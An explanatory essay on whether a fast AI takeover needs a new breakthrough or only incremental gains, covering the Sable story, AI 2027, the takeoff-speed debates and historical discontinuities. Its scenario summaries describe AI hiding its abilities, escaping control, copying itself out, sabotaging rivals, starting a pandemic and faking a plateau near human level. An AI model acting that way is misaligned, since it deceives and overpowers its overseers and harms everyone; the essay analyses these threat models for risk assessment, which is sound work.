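# Whether a rapid AI takeover requires a major further breakthrough or only incremental fixes

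## What exactly is in dispute?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people cannot take that control back. People who think a takeover could happen quickly disagree about what present AI still lacks. Some think it lacks one large idea that nobody has had yet. Others think it needs only a minor last addition, or more of the improvements that AI companies already make from one model to the next. Sceptics answer that the missing piece is large, or that calling it "one flaw" understates how big a step it would be to remove it.

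Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It differs from takeover because it could in principle end with people still in charge. A breakthrough is a new idea that further tuning or scaling of existing methods would not produce. An incremental improvement is a gain from more computing power, more data, tuning, or small changes to existing methods.

### How language models improve

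Most of the systems in question are large language models. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, receives text from books, code and the internet, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good scores. A model that has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering is called a reasoning model. After training, developers can get more out of the same model by letting it use more computing power on each answer, and by improving the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

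The evaluation organisation METR tracks the combined result with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in minutes. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that METR's trend has been roughly exponential for several years, and add that a smooth curve can still have wild results.

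The line between a breakthrough and an incremental fix is blurry in practice. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmarks on the way to modern language models, from neural networks in the 1950s through the transformer of 2017 (the network design behind today's chatbots) to long reasoning before an answer in 2024. The 2024 step kept the transformer, so it could be classed as tuning, which would mean the field has not needed a breakthrough for years. Anyone who classes it as a breakthrough will expect more of them soon.

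### Three positions

People who think a major idea is still missing point to the human brain. Its design fits into a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. They infer that some compact and powerful way of learning must exist, that language models lack it, and that companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

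Writers on AI safety call this idea the "secret sauce". Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the clearest recent defence of it in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He thinks a different kind of AI will, and that its human-level form is probably 5 to 25 years away. Once the new kind does anything impressive, he thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He also thinks something like one gaming graphics card could train a human-level version from scratch. Byrnes presents these numbers as guesses, and he doesn't argue in that essay for his premise about language models. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, also think human-level AI needs something else. Many sceptics agree that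 AI needs a new paradigm but conclude that the danger must be far away.

People who think AI lacks only a small part point to how much small differences between brains seem to achieve. Wei Dai, a long-time participant in these debates, speculated that because John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as a typical professor's, a comparable gain in AI might take only a few adjustments to a design that already almost works. He added that a fairly small project could find the adjustments first by being luckier or slightly more talented than the others. The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence*, titled after the usual nickname for the missing part, collects his argument with several others. It also describes a version about usefulness, in which an AI with an IQ of 30 might be worthless for AI research while one with an IQ of 35 could automate some piece of it, and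 the first project to get there would pull away from the rest. Dai's argument compares two brains in which everything else already works, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true of AI.

On the remaining view, no particular breakthrough is missing. Present methods still turn more computing power into more ability, so ordinary improvements can take AI to the human level and past it. Companies compete to make AI useful, so before anybody builds a powerful system, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse one.

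The second of those reasons comes from *Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). The purest version of the general view is in Tom Davidson's model of takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which assumes that a very large but highly uncertain amount of computing power would have been enough to train AI for practically all cognitive tasks using the ideas of 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment. The economist Robin Hanson made an older argument, recorded in the wiki entry *Secret sauce for intelligence*, that the vast majority of innovation in any field consists of small gains. Byrnes, who disagrees with this camp, estimates that it includes more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance. Its members can still expect rapid change, because AI that improves AI software (a software feedback loop) could produce many small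 gains quickly.

Yudkowsky's position is harder to place. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold, with a machine becoming far more powerful "once the last gear is added". That seems to describe a small missing part, as does his later phrase "a few final tweaks to the mind design". But he immediately added that the human line had enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap might be the sum of a cascade of changes. He also noted that evolution cannot literally have left out a gear, since nothing had built a working machine around the missing piece beforehand. *Missing gear for intelligence* compares other passages of his that support different answers. In one, he imagines that a seven-day lead over a competitor could grow into a technological gulf, which hardly requires a great discovery in the final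 week. In another, he describes intelligence as mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture as mostly a matter of deep insights.

His later work with Soares leaves the question open and allows for the third position too. The If Anyone Builds It page suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that AI might need an entirely different architecture and a decade of science. It also suggests that the trouble could lie in long-term memory and continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment), and that something might "click" once a company fixes them. Yudkowsky and Soares say plainly that they do not know, so quoting them as predicting either a breakthrough or a small fix leaves out part of what they wrote.

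### Large in what sense?

Part of the confusion comes from the words "large" and "small", which can refer to three separate things: how much of the existing system's design would have to change, how hard that change is to find (in years, researchers and luck), and how much more the system can do afterwards.

A small change to a design can have a large effect and still take a long time to arrive. Byrnes cites wheels on suitcases as a rare case of a valuable invention that could have come many years earlier. Wheels change very little of the suitcase, but they made luggage considerably easier to move through a railway station. People owned both wheels and suitcases for a long time before they commonly combined them. Switching from leather to moulded plastic, by contrast, changes nearly the whole case but doesn't spare the traveller from carrying it.

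Like the wheels, Byrnes's missing idea, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", is hard to find (people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking), possibly short to write down, and enormous in effect. Dai's few tweaks are also small design changes with enormous effects. So the two camps may agree about the size of the change and what it would do, but they disagree about how new the idea is and how hard it is to find. People who think nothing is missing expect each change to be modest in difficulty, size and effect, but the total to be large.

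"AI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer" and "AI is decades away" are also separate claims. Alexander makes this point with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that after *a* years without something, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for it is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance that a comparable advance takes more than nine further years is 9/18, or one half. The chance that it takes more than three is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance that it arrives within three. The rule uses only elapsed time, and one interval between inventions is weak evidence about the next.

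A great idea might not take effect immediately, either. *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that researchers might understand everything important but lack the computing power to run it cheaply, or need years of tinkering to make it work. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time because the data centres now exist.

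### Fast and discontinuous

A discontinuity is a jump in ability, or in its rate of growth, well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps in years of past progress, so an advance equal to twenty years of progress at the old pace is a twenty-year discontinuity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any cognitive task.) Speed is measured in calendar time. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

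The essay *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a sudden jump in AI capabilities from progress that is very steep but continuous. The two can look the same from a distance, but continuous progress passes through intermediate stages, such as AI that reasons generally within limits or AI that tries to deceive people and is bad at it. A takeoff can therefore be both fast and continuous, which the AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, also stresses. A takeover does not strictly require a sudden jump either. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* says that AI could take over the world "without a step change in anything", though its author thought this less likely.

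Under the debate's standard test, which Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of under 3% a year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of the debate on Astral Codex Ten. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval, and a transition of four years or so would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

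*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* identifies a weakness in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which measures the whole economy even though AI may be a tiny part of it until late. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and that part grows smoothly, tenfold every year, while everything else stands still. Total output rises by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. When the first one-year doubling begins, output has grown by only about an eighth, so no four-year doubling has come first. The takeoff therefore fails the test even though AI output never jumps.

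Yudkowsky's side of the argument relies on a similar gap between a smooth measure and what people notice. Alexander illustrates it with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. Whether the AI's progress looks discontinuous depends on whether one plots its IQ or the consequences.

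### Why the answer matters

If AI improves in visible steps, people get warning and can practise on weaker systems before they meet stronger ones. Researchers can test AI slightly below the human level, and governments have time to act. If most of the improvement comes from a single late discovery, the methods for controlling the resulting system have to be ready before it exists. Byrnes expects the second case, with no deployment of the dangerous kind of AI, even inside a company, before it can take over.

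Continuous progress helps developers less if it is fast enough. A reader of *Continuity Assumptions* asked how a true jump differs in practice from smooth improvement from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The author replied that developers who watch a continuous process can slow it down or stop it. This works only if they can tell how far the AI has progressed, and another reader objected that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau near the human level while it kept improving. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the speed affects only how early people have to act, not the outcome.

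## Does the best-known takeover story depend on a new invention?

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. The story begins when a company tries a new technique. If the plot depends on that technique, the story supports the people who think AI still needs a breakthrough. Otherwise, the technique may be little more than a plot convenience.

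### What is new about Sable

A company called Galvanic (DeepAI in Alexander's review of the book) has just trained Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard math problems. Sable differs from the chatbots of 2025 in three main ways, which AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* documents with passages from the book. It has long-term memory, so it can remember what it learns. It follows a "parallel scaling law", which means it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. It reasons mostly in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but talks to people in English.

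Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Each chip produces a hundred vectors a second, so the run produces more than a trillion vectors, each containing 16,384 numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that if one vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

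That total would matter much less without the parallel scaling law. One chip's share of the run is 5.76 million vectors, or thirty days of thinking at the same human rate. Running 200,000 ordinary copies of a model would be something like having 200,000 people each spend a month on the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares instead describe 200,000 brains that share their memories and whatever they learn, so the months add up to one long period of thought.

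During the night, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that safeguards that worked on earlier models no longer catch what they should. Sable decides to escape Galvanic's control and hides this from the company. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, but holds back because a proof would attract too much attention. Later it copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money and human helpers, and sabotages rival AI projects. It then starts a pandemic, and people give it more and more computing power in the hope of finding treatments. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after it has the upper hand.

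### Would such an invention be unusual?

Alexander objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume parallel scaling without justification, though he doesn't find it especially implausible. He also objects that it changes the story from the one most people who worry about AI expect, in which many competing systems improve over several years, to one in which a single system goes from safe to dangerous in one night. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, this is their main disagreement with everybody else and they should have defended it at length. If they don't think it's likely, he sees no reason to include it except to make the story favour their case.

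In *The title is reasonable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2025) defended the book against several critics, including Alexander. In the comments, he argued that parallel scaling is a fairly ordinary kind of innovation, comparable to the chain of thought that reasoning models write out. He pointed out that the curves of AI progress consist of many separate advances, and look smooth because most of these are small and new ones keep arriving. When a company finds a technique that works, it usually tries it with at least twice as much computing power, and often more. Sometimes this scale-up will improve the model more than it improves the safeguards, and nobody can easily predict when. Raemon also noted that the story has no date. If it takes place ten years from now, a large advance could still lie close to the long-run trend.

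Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he roughly agreed with Raemon's description of how progress works, but thought Galvanic would probably find a poor version of parallel scaling before a good one. The poor version would already be worth using, and the company would have to tune it and measure how it scales before committing 200,000 chips to it. In the book, by contrast, Greenblatt wrote in *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, the technique looks like a single large breakthrough, the company does little to measure what Sable can do, and no other AI system does anything that matters.

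He was also struck by how badly Galvanic misjudges its own model. Its engineers are impressed when Sable proves some modest theorems, although it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Either there has been a large jump since the previous model, or each generation of models has been hiding more of its ability than the last. Greenblatt put the cost of a run that could produce such a proof at around $3 million, assuming $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. At those prices, the full sixteen hours on 200,000 chips would actually cost between $6 million and $13 million, which is still cheap for a result this important. An AI that could do this would be useful for all kinds of other work. So would its slightly weaker predecessors, which should have changed the world noticeably by the time Sable appeared.

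Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly criticizes the assumptions about the world around Sable. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. A deadly plague goes on for years without anybody suspecting an AI. Kraus thinks these assumptions are unrealistic even now, and much less plausible once AI has reached Sable's level.

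Greenblatt ranked the story at about the top 15% for discontinuity among the outcomes he expects, and AI 2027, a well-known rival scenario, at about the top 35%. So he expects a smaller jump than either story contains, though he considers both possible. He added that a more continuous takeoff might still be fast and unsafe.

### The same plot without the new features

AI in Context, a video channel, retold the story in a 40-minute video and left out all three features. Its version of Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The makers also reduced the amount of thinking it does. They explain that they wanted a simpler story and an AI closer to the language models people already use, and they argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario, without any major architectural breakthrough. (They removed long-term memory only for simplicity,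 so that particular change wasn't meant as a claim about what an AI would need.)

The plot still requires quite a lot. Separate copies that don't share memories have to stay on the same side, either because training gave them the same aims or because they manage to coordinate. An AI that reasons in words also leaves a record its developers can read, so they must overlook or misunderstand the warning signs.

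A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, suggested how a company could misunderstand an AI that thinks only in English. Suppose a model that has always meant what it wrote begins to use sarcasm, and a humourless overseer can still read the words but gets their meaning wrong. This requires no new architecture, although the change in the model's thinking would still have to get past any other checks the company uses.

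In AI in Context's video, Sable also changes its own weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, while in the book it can only influence the training that Galvanic carries out. The retelling therefore removes long-term memory but gives the AI another way to make lasting changes to itself. To do this well, a model would need considerable skill at AI research, access to its own weights, and enough computing power to retrain them. The video removes the special architecture, but its Sable still has to be much more capable than the models of 2025.

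### The gradual story also contains inventions

AI 2027, the scenario that critics often contrast with Sable's, also relies on more than scaling up existing methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds a series of models. One of them, Agent-2, never really finishes training, because OpenBrain updates its weights every day. In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two major algorithmic advances. One lets a model carry its reasoning forward in vectors instead of text and gives it a form of memory. The other is a more efficient way to train a model on the results of its own long, compute-intensive attempts at hard tasks. OpenBrain uses both in Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it in parallel.

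Two of Sable's three features, lasting learning and reasoning in vectors, therefore also appear in the gradual story, AI 2027. But AI 2027 has no law by which all the copies combine into one much better mind. The two stories also differ in who makes the discoveries. Galvanic already has parallel scaling when Sable's story begins, whereas OpenBrain makes its advances with the help of a weaker AI. This software feedback loop makes new ideas part of the forecast. Someone who expects AI to automate research can expect breakthroughs without knowing what they will be.

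Part of Alexander's objection to the Sable story therefore applies to a scenario he helped write. AI 2027 is easier to defend, because it has separate published forecasts to support the pace of events, and because each advance leads to another model that OpenBrain can study. It also suggests substitutes in case reasoning in vectors never becomes practical. For example, models might learn artificial languages that people find hard to interpret. The plot depends on AI reasoning becoming hard to monitor, but not much on which technique causes that.

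The intermediate models give people more chances to react. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them, and the scenario then splits into two endings depending on what the company does. In one, OpenBrain carries on and AI takes over. AI 2027 is more gradual than the Sable story, but it still combines several large advances with a takeover.

### Does the book's argument need a jump?

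Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, focuses more on the argument that the story is supposed to illustrate. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, or giving it goals compatible with human survival. Collier replies that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one attempt. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depends on a radical discontinuity between present AI and the dangerous kind, and that they barely argue for one. They give fast takeoff two sentences in the book's introduction. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that in practice it has spent plenty of time there.

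*Contra Collier on IABIED*, by a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that their case does not depend on AI rapidly improving itself or on the new scaling law. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until after people had lost control, to show that a takeover would not require rapid self-improvement. Their colleague compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected late. What people already know about spacecraft helps, but they still get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because failure kills everyone.

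In a comment on that reply, Collier conceded that she had used the most extreme description of the book's position and that it wasn't accurate. She still maintained that the scenario makes sense only with a sharp break between Sable and earlier systems. As she put it, Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. She also objected to the idea that AI becomes able to take over the world at some fixed level of intelligence. In her view, that ability also depends on everybody else, and there may be a wide range of intelligence in which AI outperforms human experts but still couldn't defeat humanity alone.

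The asteroid comparison shows why a final failure could be irreversible, but not why practice on weaker AI would teach people too little. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano's criticism of Yudkowsky for conflating these two claims. (FOOM is a nickname for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.) Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Kraus likewise asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to win.

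The reply to Collier does offer one reason to expect a break. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over gains little by plotting, so it might not try. The first AI that puts serious effort into plotting could then be the first with a real chance of success. Its abilities might have improved smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly, so tests on earlier models would have missed the problem. The reply says that the first dangerous AI may or may not resemble current models. This seems a good reason for caution, but it supports much less confidence than Yudkowsky has.

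Other commenters argued about how much Galvanic had invented. Collier had described the plot as resting on one breakthrough. A defender of the book counted three, one for each of Sable's special features, and said that this was normal for a new generation of models. The commenter said that between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI added extensive training with tools and memory, reinforcement learning on difficult problems with a private space for reasoning, and large amounts of AI-generated training data. The commenter expected real progress to be somewhat more continuous than in the story, and thought a fair critic could place the story at about the 80th percentile of weirdness given current trends, which is close to Greenblatt's top 15%. The book's defenders and its more sympathetic critics seem to disagree more about whether the book's argument needs the unusual part of the story than about how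 unusual the story is.

### What the story can establish

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have predicted the details. In "Why did you pick this setup?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the plot follows one arbitrary route among many to the same endpoint. They also sketch a version that requires no single overnight invention, in which things go mostly fine until, one ordinary Tuesday, a group of coordinated AIs becomes capable of cutting humanity out.

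Yudkowsky and Soares consider even the published story slow. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and let it reach superintelligence straight away. This is consistent with Alexander and Greenblatt's complaint about a sudden jump in the same story, because the jump happens at the beginning, when Sable becomes far more capable than Galvanic realises, and the takeover that follows is comparatively slow.

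The book's use of parallel scaling doesn't prove that a takeover needs a breakthrough, because a coherent story can show how events might fit together without ruling out every route that lacks the invention. AI in Context's retelling, in which Sable wins without the scaling law, doesn't prove the opposite, because in fiction the writers decide whether each step succeeds. It doesn't establish how much better than present models a real AI would have to be, or whether ordinary improvements would get it there.

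The general claim can be likely even if one detail of the story is unlikely. Suppose ten possible inventions could each replace parallel scaling in the story, and each independently had a 10% chance of arriving within a decade. The chance of getting at least one would be about 65%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably say that their argument doesn't depend on parallel scaling. But the 65% comes entirely from assuming that ten such inventions exist and that each has a fair chance of arriving, and the Sable story gives no evidence for either assumption.

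## What does the history of engineering say about a last missing part?

Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an extremely powerful one. His case for gradual progress also requires that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing nearly as much economic growth and military power as the extremely powerful one. He argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much and training an AI that merely transformed it. A small missing part could therefore produce a sudden takeover only if nobody built the version without it or that version was nearly useless.

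Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a written exchange. Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse earlier version usually exists in some sense, but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights, he wrote, need not have 95% of the ability of an AI with all 20. (Having 95% of the insights would imply 95% of the ability only if the insights mattered equally and their effects added up.) He asked for an example of a company that came before Amazon, shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much. He asked the same about Bitcoin, which had no predecessor that used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thought that the slightly worse AI might exist only as a small experiment, because a board needs to see an exciting result before it spends $100 million on scaling.

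Christiano replied that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology. He argued that if the final prototype can make itself superintelligent in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have become superintelligent first. Yudkowsky suggested an AI that only starts working once somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a standard trick that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best projects in the world, because their engineers have already found the easy improvements.

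This makes Amazon and Bitcoin weaker examples than they look. A company can have nearly all of Amazon's ideas and still lose most of the customers, since shoppers have little reason to use the second-best shop. Control over the world might work the same way, but then competition could magnify a small lead even without a jump in the technology. To answer Christiano, Yudkowsky needs cases in which the ability itself was almost absent until the last part was added. His engineering examples include the first nuclear reactor, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb.

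### The Chicago reactor

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, and the rest escape or are absorbed by other materials. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons from each split atom that split another. A reaction that starts with *N* neutrons has *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations.

Yudkowsky's example compares two chain reactions, one with a *k* of 0.999 and the other with a *k* of 1.001, a difference of only 0.2%. If each starts with a million neutrons and runs for 10,000 generations, the first ends with about 45 neutrons and the second with about 22 billion. He used this example in reply to Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted that order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour.

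A reaction past this threshold grows, but not necessarily quickly. Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago took a real reactor past it on 2 December 1942. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives the observed *k* as about 1.0006 without any neutron absorbers in place. At that value, the reaction doubles about every 1,155 generations. One doubling would take just over a second if a generation lasted a thousandth of a second, and about two minutes if it lasted a tenth of a second.

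The last missing part was very small. The Nuclear Museum recounts that Fermi ordered a colleague to pull out the final rod of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, by another 12 inches. Yudkowsky is right that an almost critical reactor had existed only an hour or so before, but moving the rod was easy because everything else was ready. *THE FIRST ATOMIC FILE*, a narrative based on participants' accounts, dates the start of the experiments to measure *k* in uranium to July 1941, seventeen months before the rod was moved. Fermi writes in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that construction took October and November 1942 and that such an experiment requires many physicists.

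The immediate effect was small as well. The team let the reactor reach half a watt that day, and it never ran above 200 watts, about as much as two or three old-fashioned light bulbs. The result mattered because the reaction could now sustain itself, which allowed physicists to plan much larger reactors.

Fermi's team knew that *k* was the number that mattered and had spent more than a year trying to raise it, so they were not surprised when it crossed the threshold. The timing was harder to predict. Smyth reports that the reactor worked when it was only partly complete, which showed that the earlier experiments had underestimated *k*. AI researchers are in a worse position because they have no agreed equivalent of *k* to measure. When Christiano asked about the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky himself wondered what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

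The comparison also leaves out human researchers. A chain reaction below the threshold dies out, but AI research continues even if AI can't sustain it, because people do the work. Christiano expects AI to add to their output gradually, until people and AI together make progress twice as fast as before. Suppose that human researchers contribute 100 units of progress a year, and that AI contributes one unit in the first year and doubles its contribution annually. The total is 101 units in the first year, 164 in the seventh and 356 in the ninth. Annual progress more than triples, but it doesn't switch from dying out to exploding in any year.

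Yudkowsky's threshold could still matter if a slight improvement in AI raised its contribution to research from almost nothing to a great deal. Yudkowsky and Christiano also nearly agreed about one special case. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day started using it.

### The Wright brothers' aeroplane

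The Wright Flyer of 1903 looks more like a machine that does nothing until it suddenly works. The brothers built prototypes, but as Yudkowsky points out, these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Apart from gliders, there was little between flying and not flying. The brothers lacked a good wing shape, a light enough engine and a reliable way to steer, and they took several years to develop all three, with the help of a wind tunnel. Few other people were seriously working on the problem, so a small team could get far ahead.

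For some time after that, the Flyer changed very little. Timothy Lee, a journalist, writes in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* that everybody has heard of the flight at Kitty Hawk, but few people know about the years of difficult work, before and after it, that went into a commercially viable aeroplane. Lee expects AI to develop in the same way, with no single moment that changes everything.

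*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) collects figures that mostly support him. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners were averaging by 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew just hundreds of feet at a time, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes therefore became faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

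AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last expanded in 2020) counts that flight as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. In the airspeed record, by contrast, it found only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956. One of the largest jumps in the history of flight therefore came from ordinary improvements in range, sixteen years after the aeroplane was invented.

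Long-range missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts most of the way, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing. The first one to cross was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that people who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted this.

These two cases seem to deserve more attention than the Flyer in the debate about AI, because they show how steady improvement can end in a sudden change. An AI might reason better every year but remain too unreliable to work alone. Once it became reliable enough, people would see the effect of all those years of improvement at once. This would happen only if reliability, like range, has a minimum below which the other improvements are useless.

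### Atomic bombs and guns

Atomic bombs are the clearest jump. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to improve from around half the power of TNT per unit of weight to around twice. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on costs was weak.

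Grace identifies four possible explanations for the jump. Fission was newly discovered and released far more energy than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists realised a bomb was possible, it was already well worth trying to build one on a huge scale. And a chain reaction requires a critical mass of material.

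The LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* says it is a mistake to credit the atomic bomb to critical mass alone, as people sometimes do, because learning to produce enough uranium and plutonium was part of the progress too. A commenter replied that anyone can make a historical jump look gradual by choosing a convenient measure and period. Both have a point. The stock of material grew gradually, but explosive power did not grow in step with it, because a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass.

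The bomb therefore gives little support to the view that AI lacks only a small part, because the missing material was extremely hard to produce even after the Chicago reactor had worked. The bomb fits better with the view that AI needs a major discovery, though a great deal of engineering may have to follow.

Guns developed much more gradually. Early guns were slower to fire and less accurate than crossbows, but they did more damage and were easier to use, so armies had a reason to buy them while gunsmiths worked on the faults. Muskets and rifles followed. AI Impacts looked into a suggestion that breech-loading rifles, which are loaded from the rear of the barrel, might have been a sudden advance. It found that other guns of the time already fired about as fast, although it didn't rule out a jump in some other measure. No single missing part held guns back, since each addition was fairly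 modest and guns were already useful without it.

Thomas Savery built a steam pump in 1698, and 126 years passed before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such engines could be. In the meantime, engineers improved engines that already did useful work. The designers of the atomic bomb, by contrast, had the theory first and could calculate what they needed before they built anything. AI looks more like steam in this respect, because developers usually get a model to work before anyone can explain how it works.

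### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts tried to count jumps rather than rely on examples, which anyone can choose to suit their side. Its researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom they offered a bounty. For each one, they chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and assembled its history. Because they were looking for jumps, they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

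AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year jump. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer jumps large. It also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

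They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The results depend a good deal on which curve the researchers expected a trend to follow. For example, they measured 17 moderate jumps in the size of Royal Navy warships, but all 17 disappear if one assumes that ship size followed an ever steeper curve.

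The ten events include the atomic bomb, the flight of 1919 and the missile of 1957. Several of the others had surprisingly little practical effect. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds. The German army's Paris Gun of the First World War could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was only accurate enough to hit a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable represents a jump of about 2,000 years for a message of 140 characters, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

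The kind of measure makes a large difference:

| What the trend measures | Example | Trends | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| A basic technical quantity | Light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| How well a product does its main job | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
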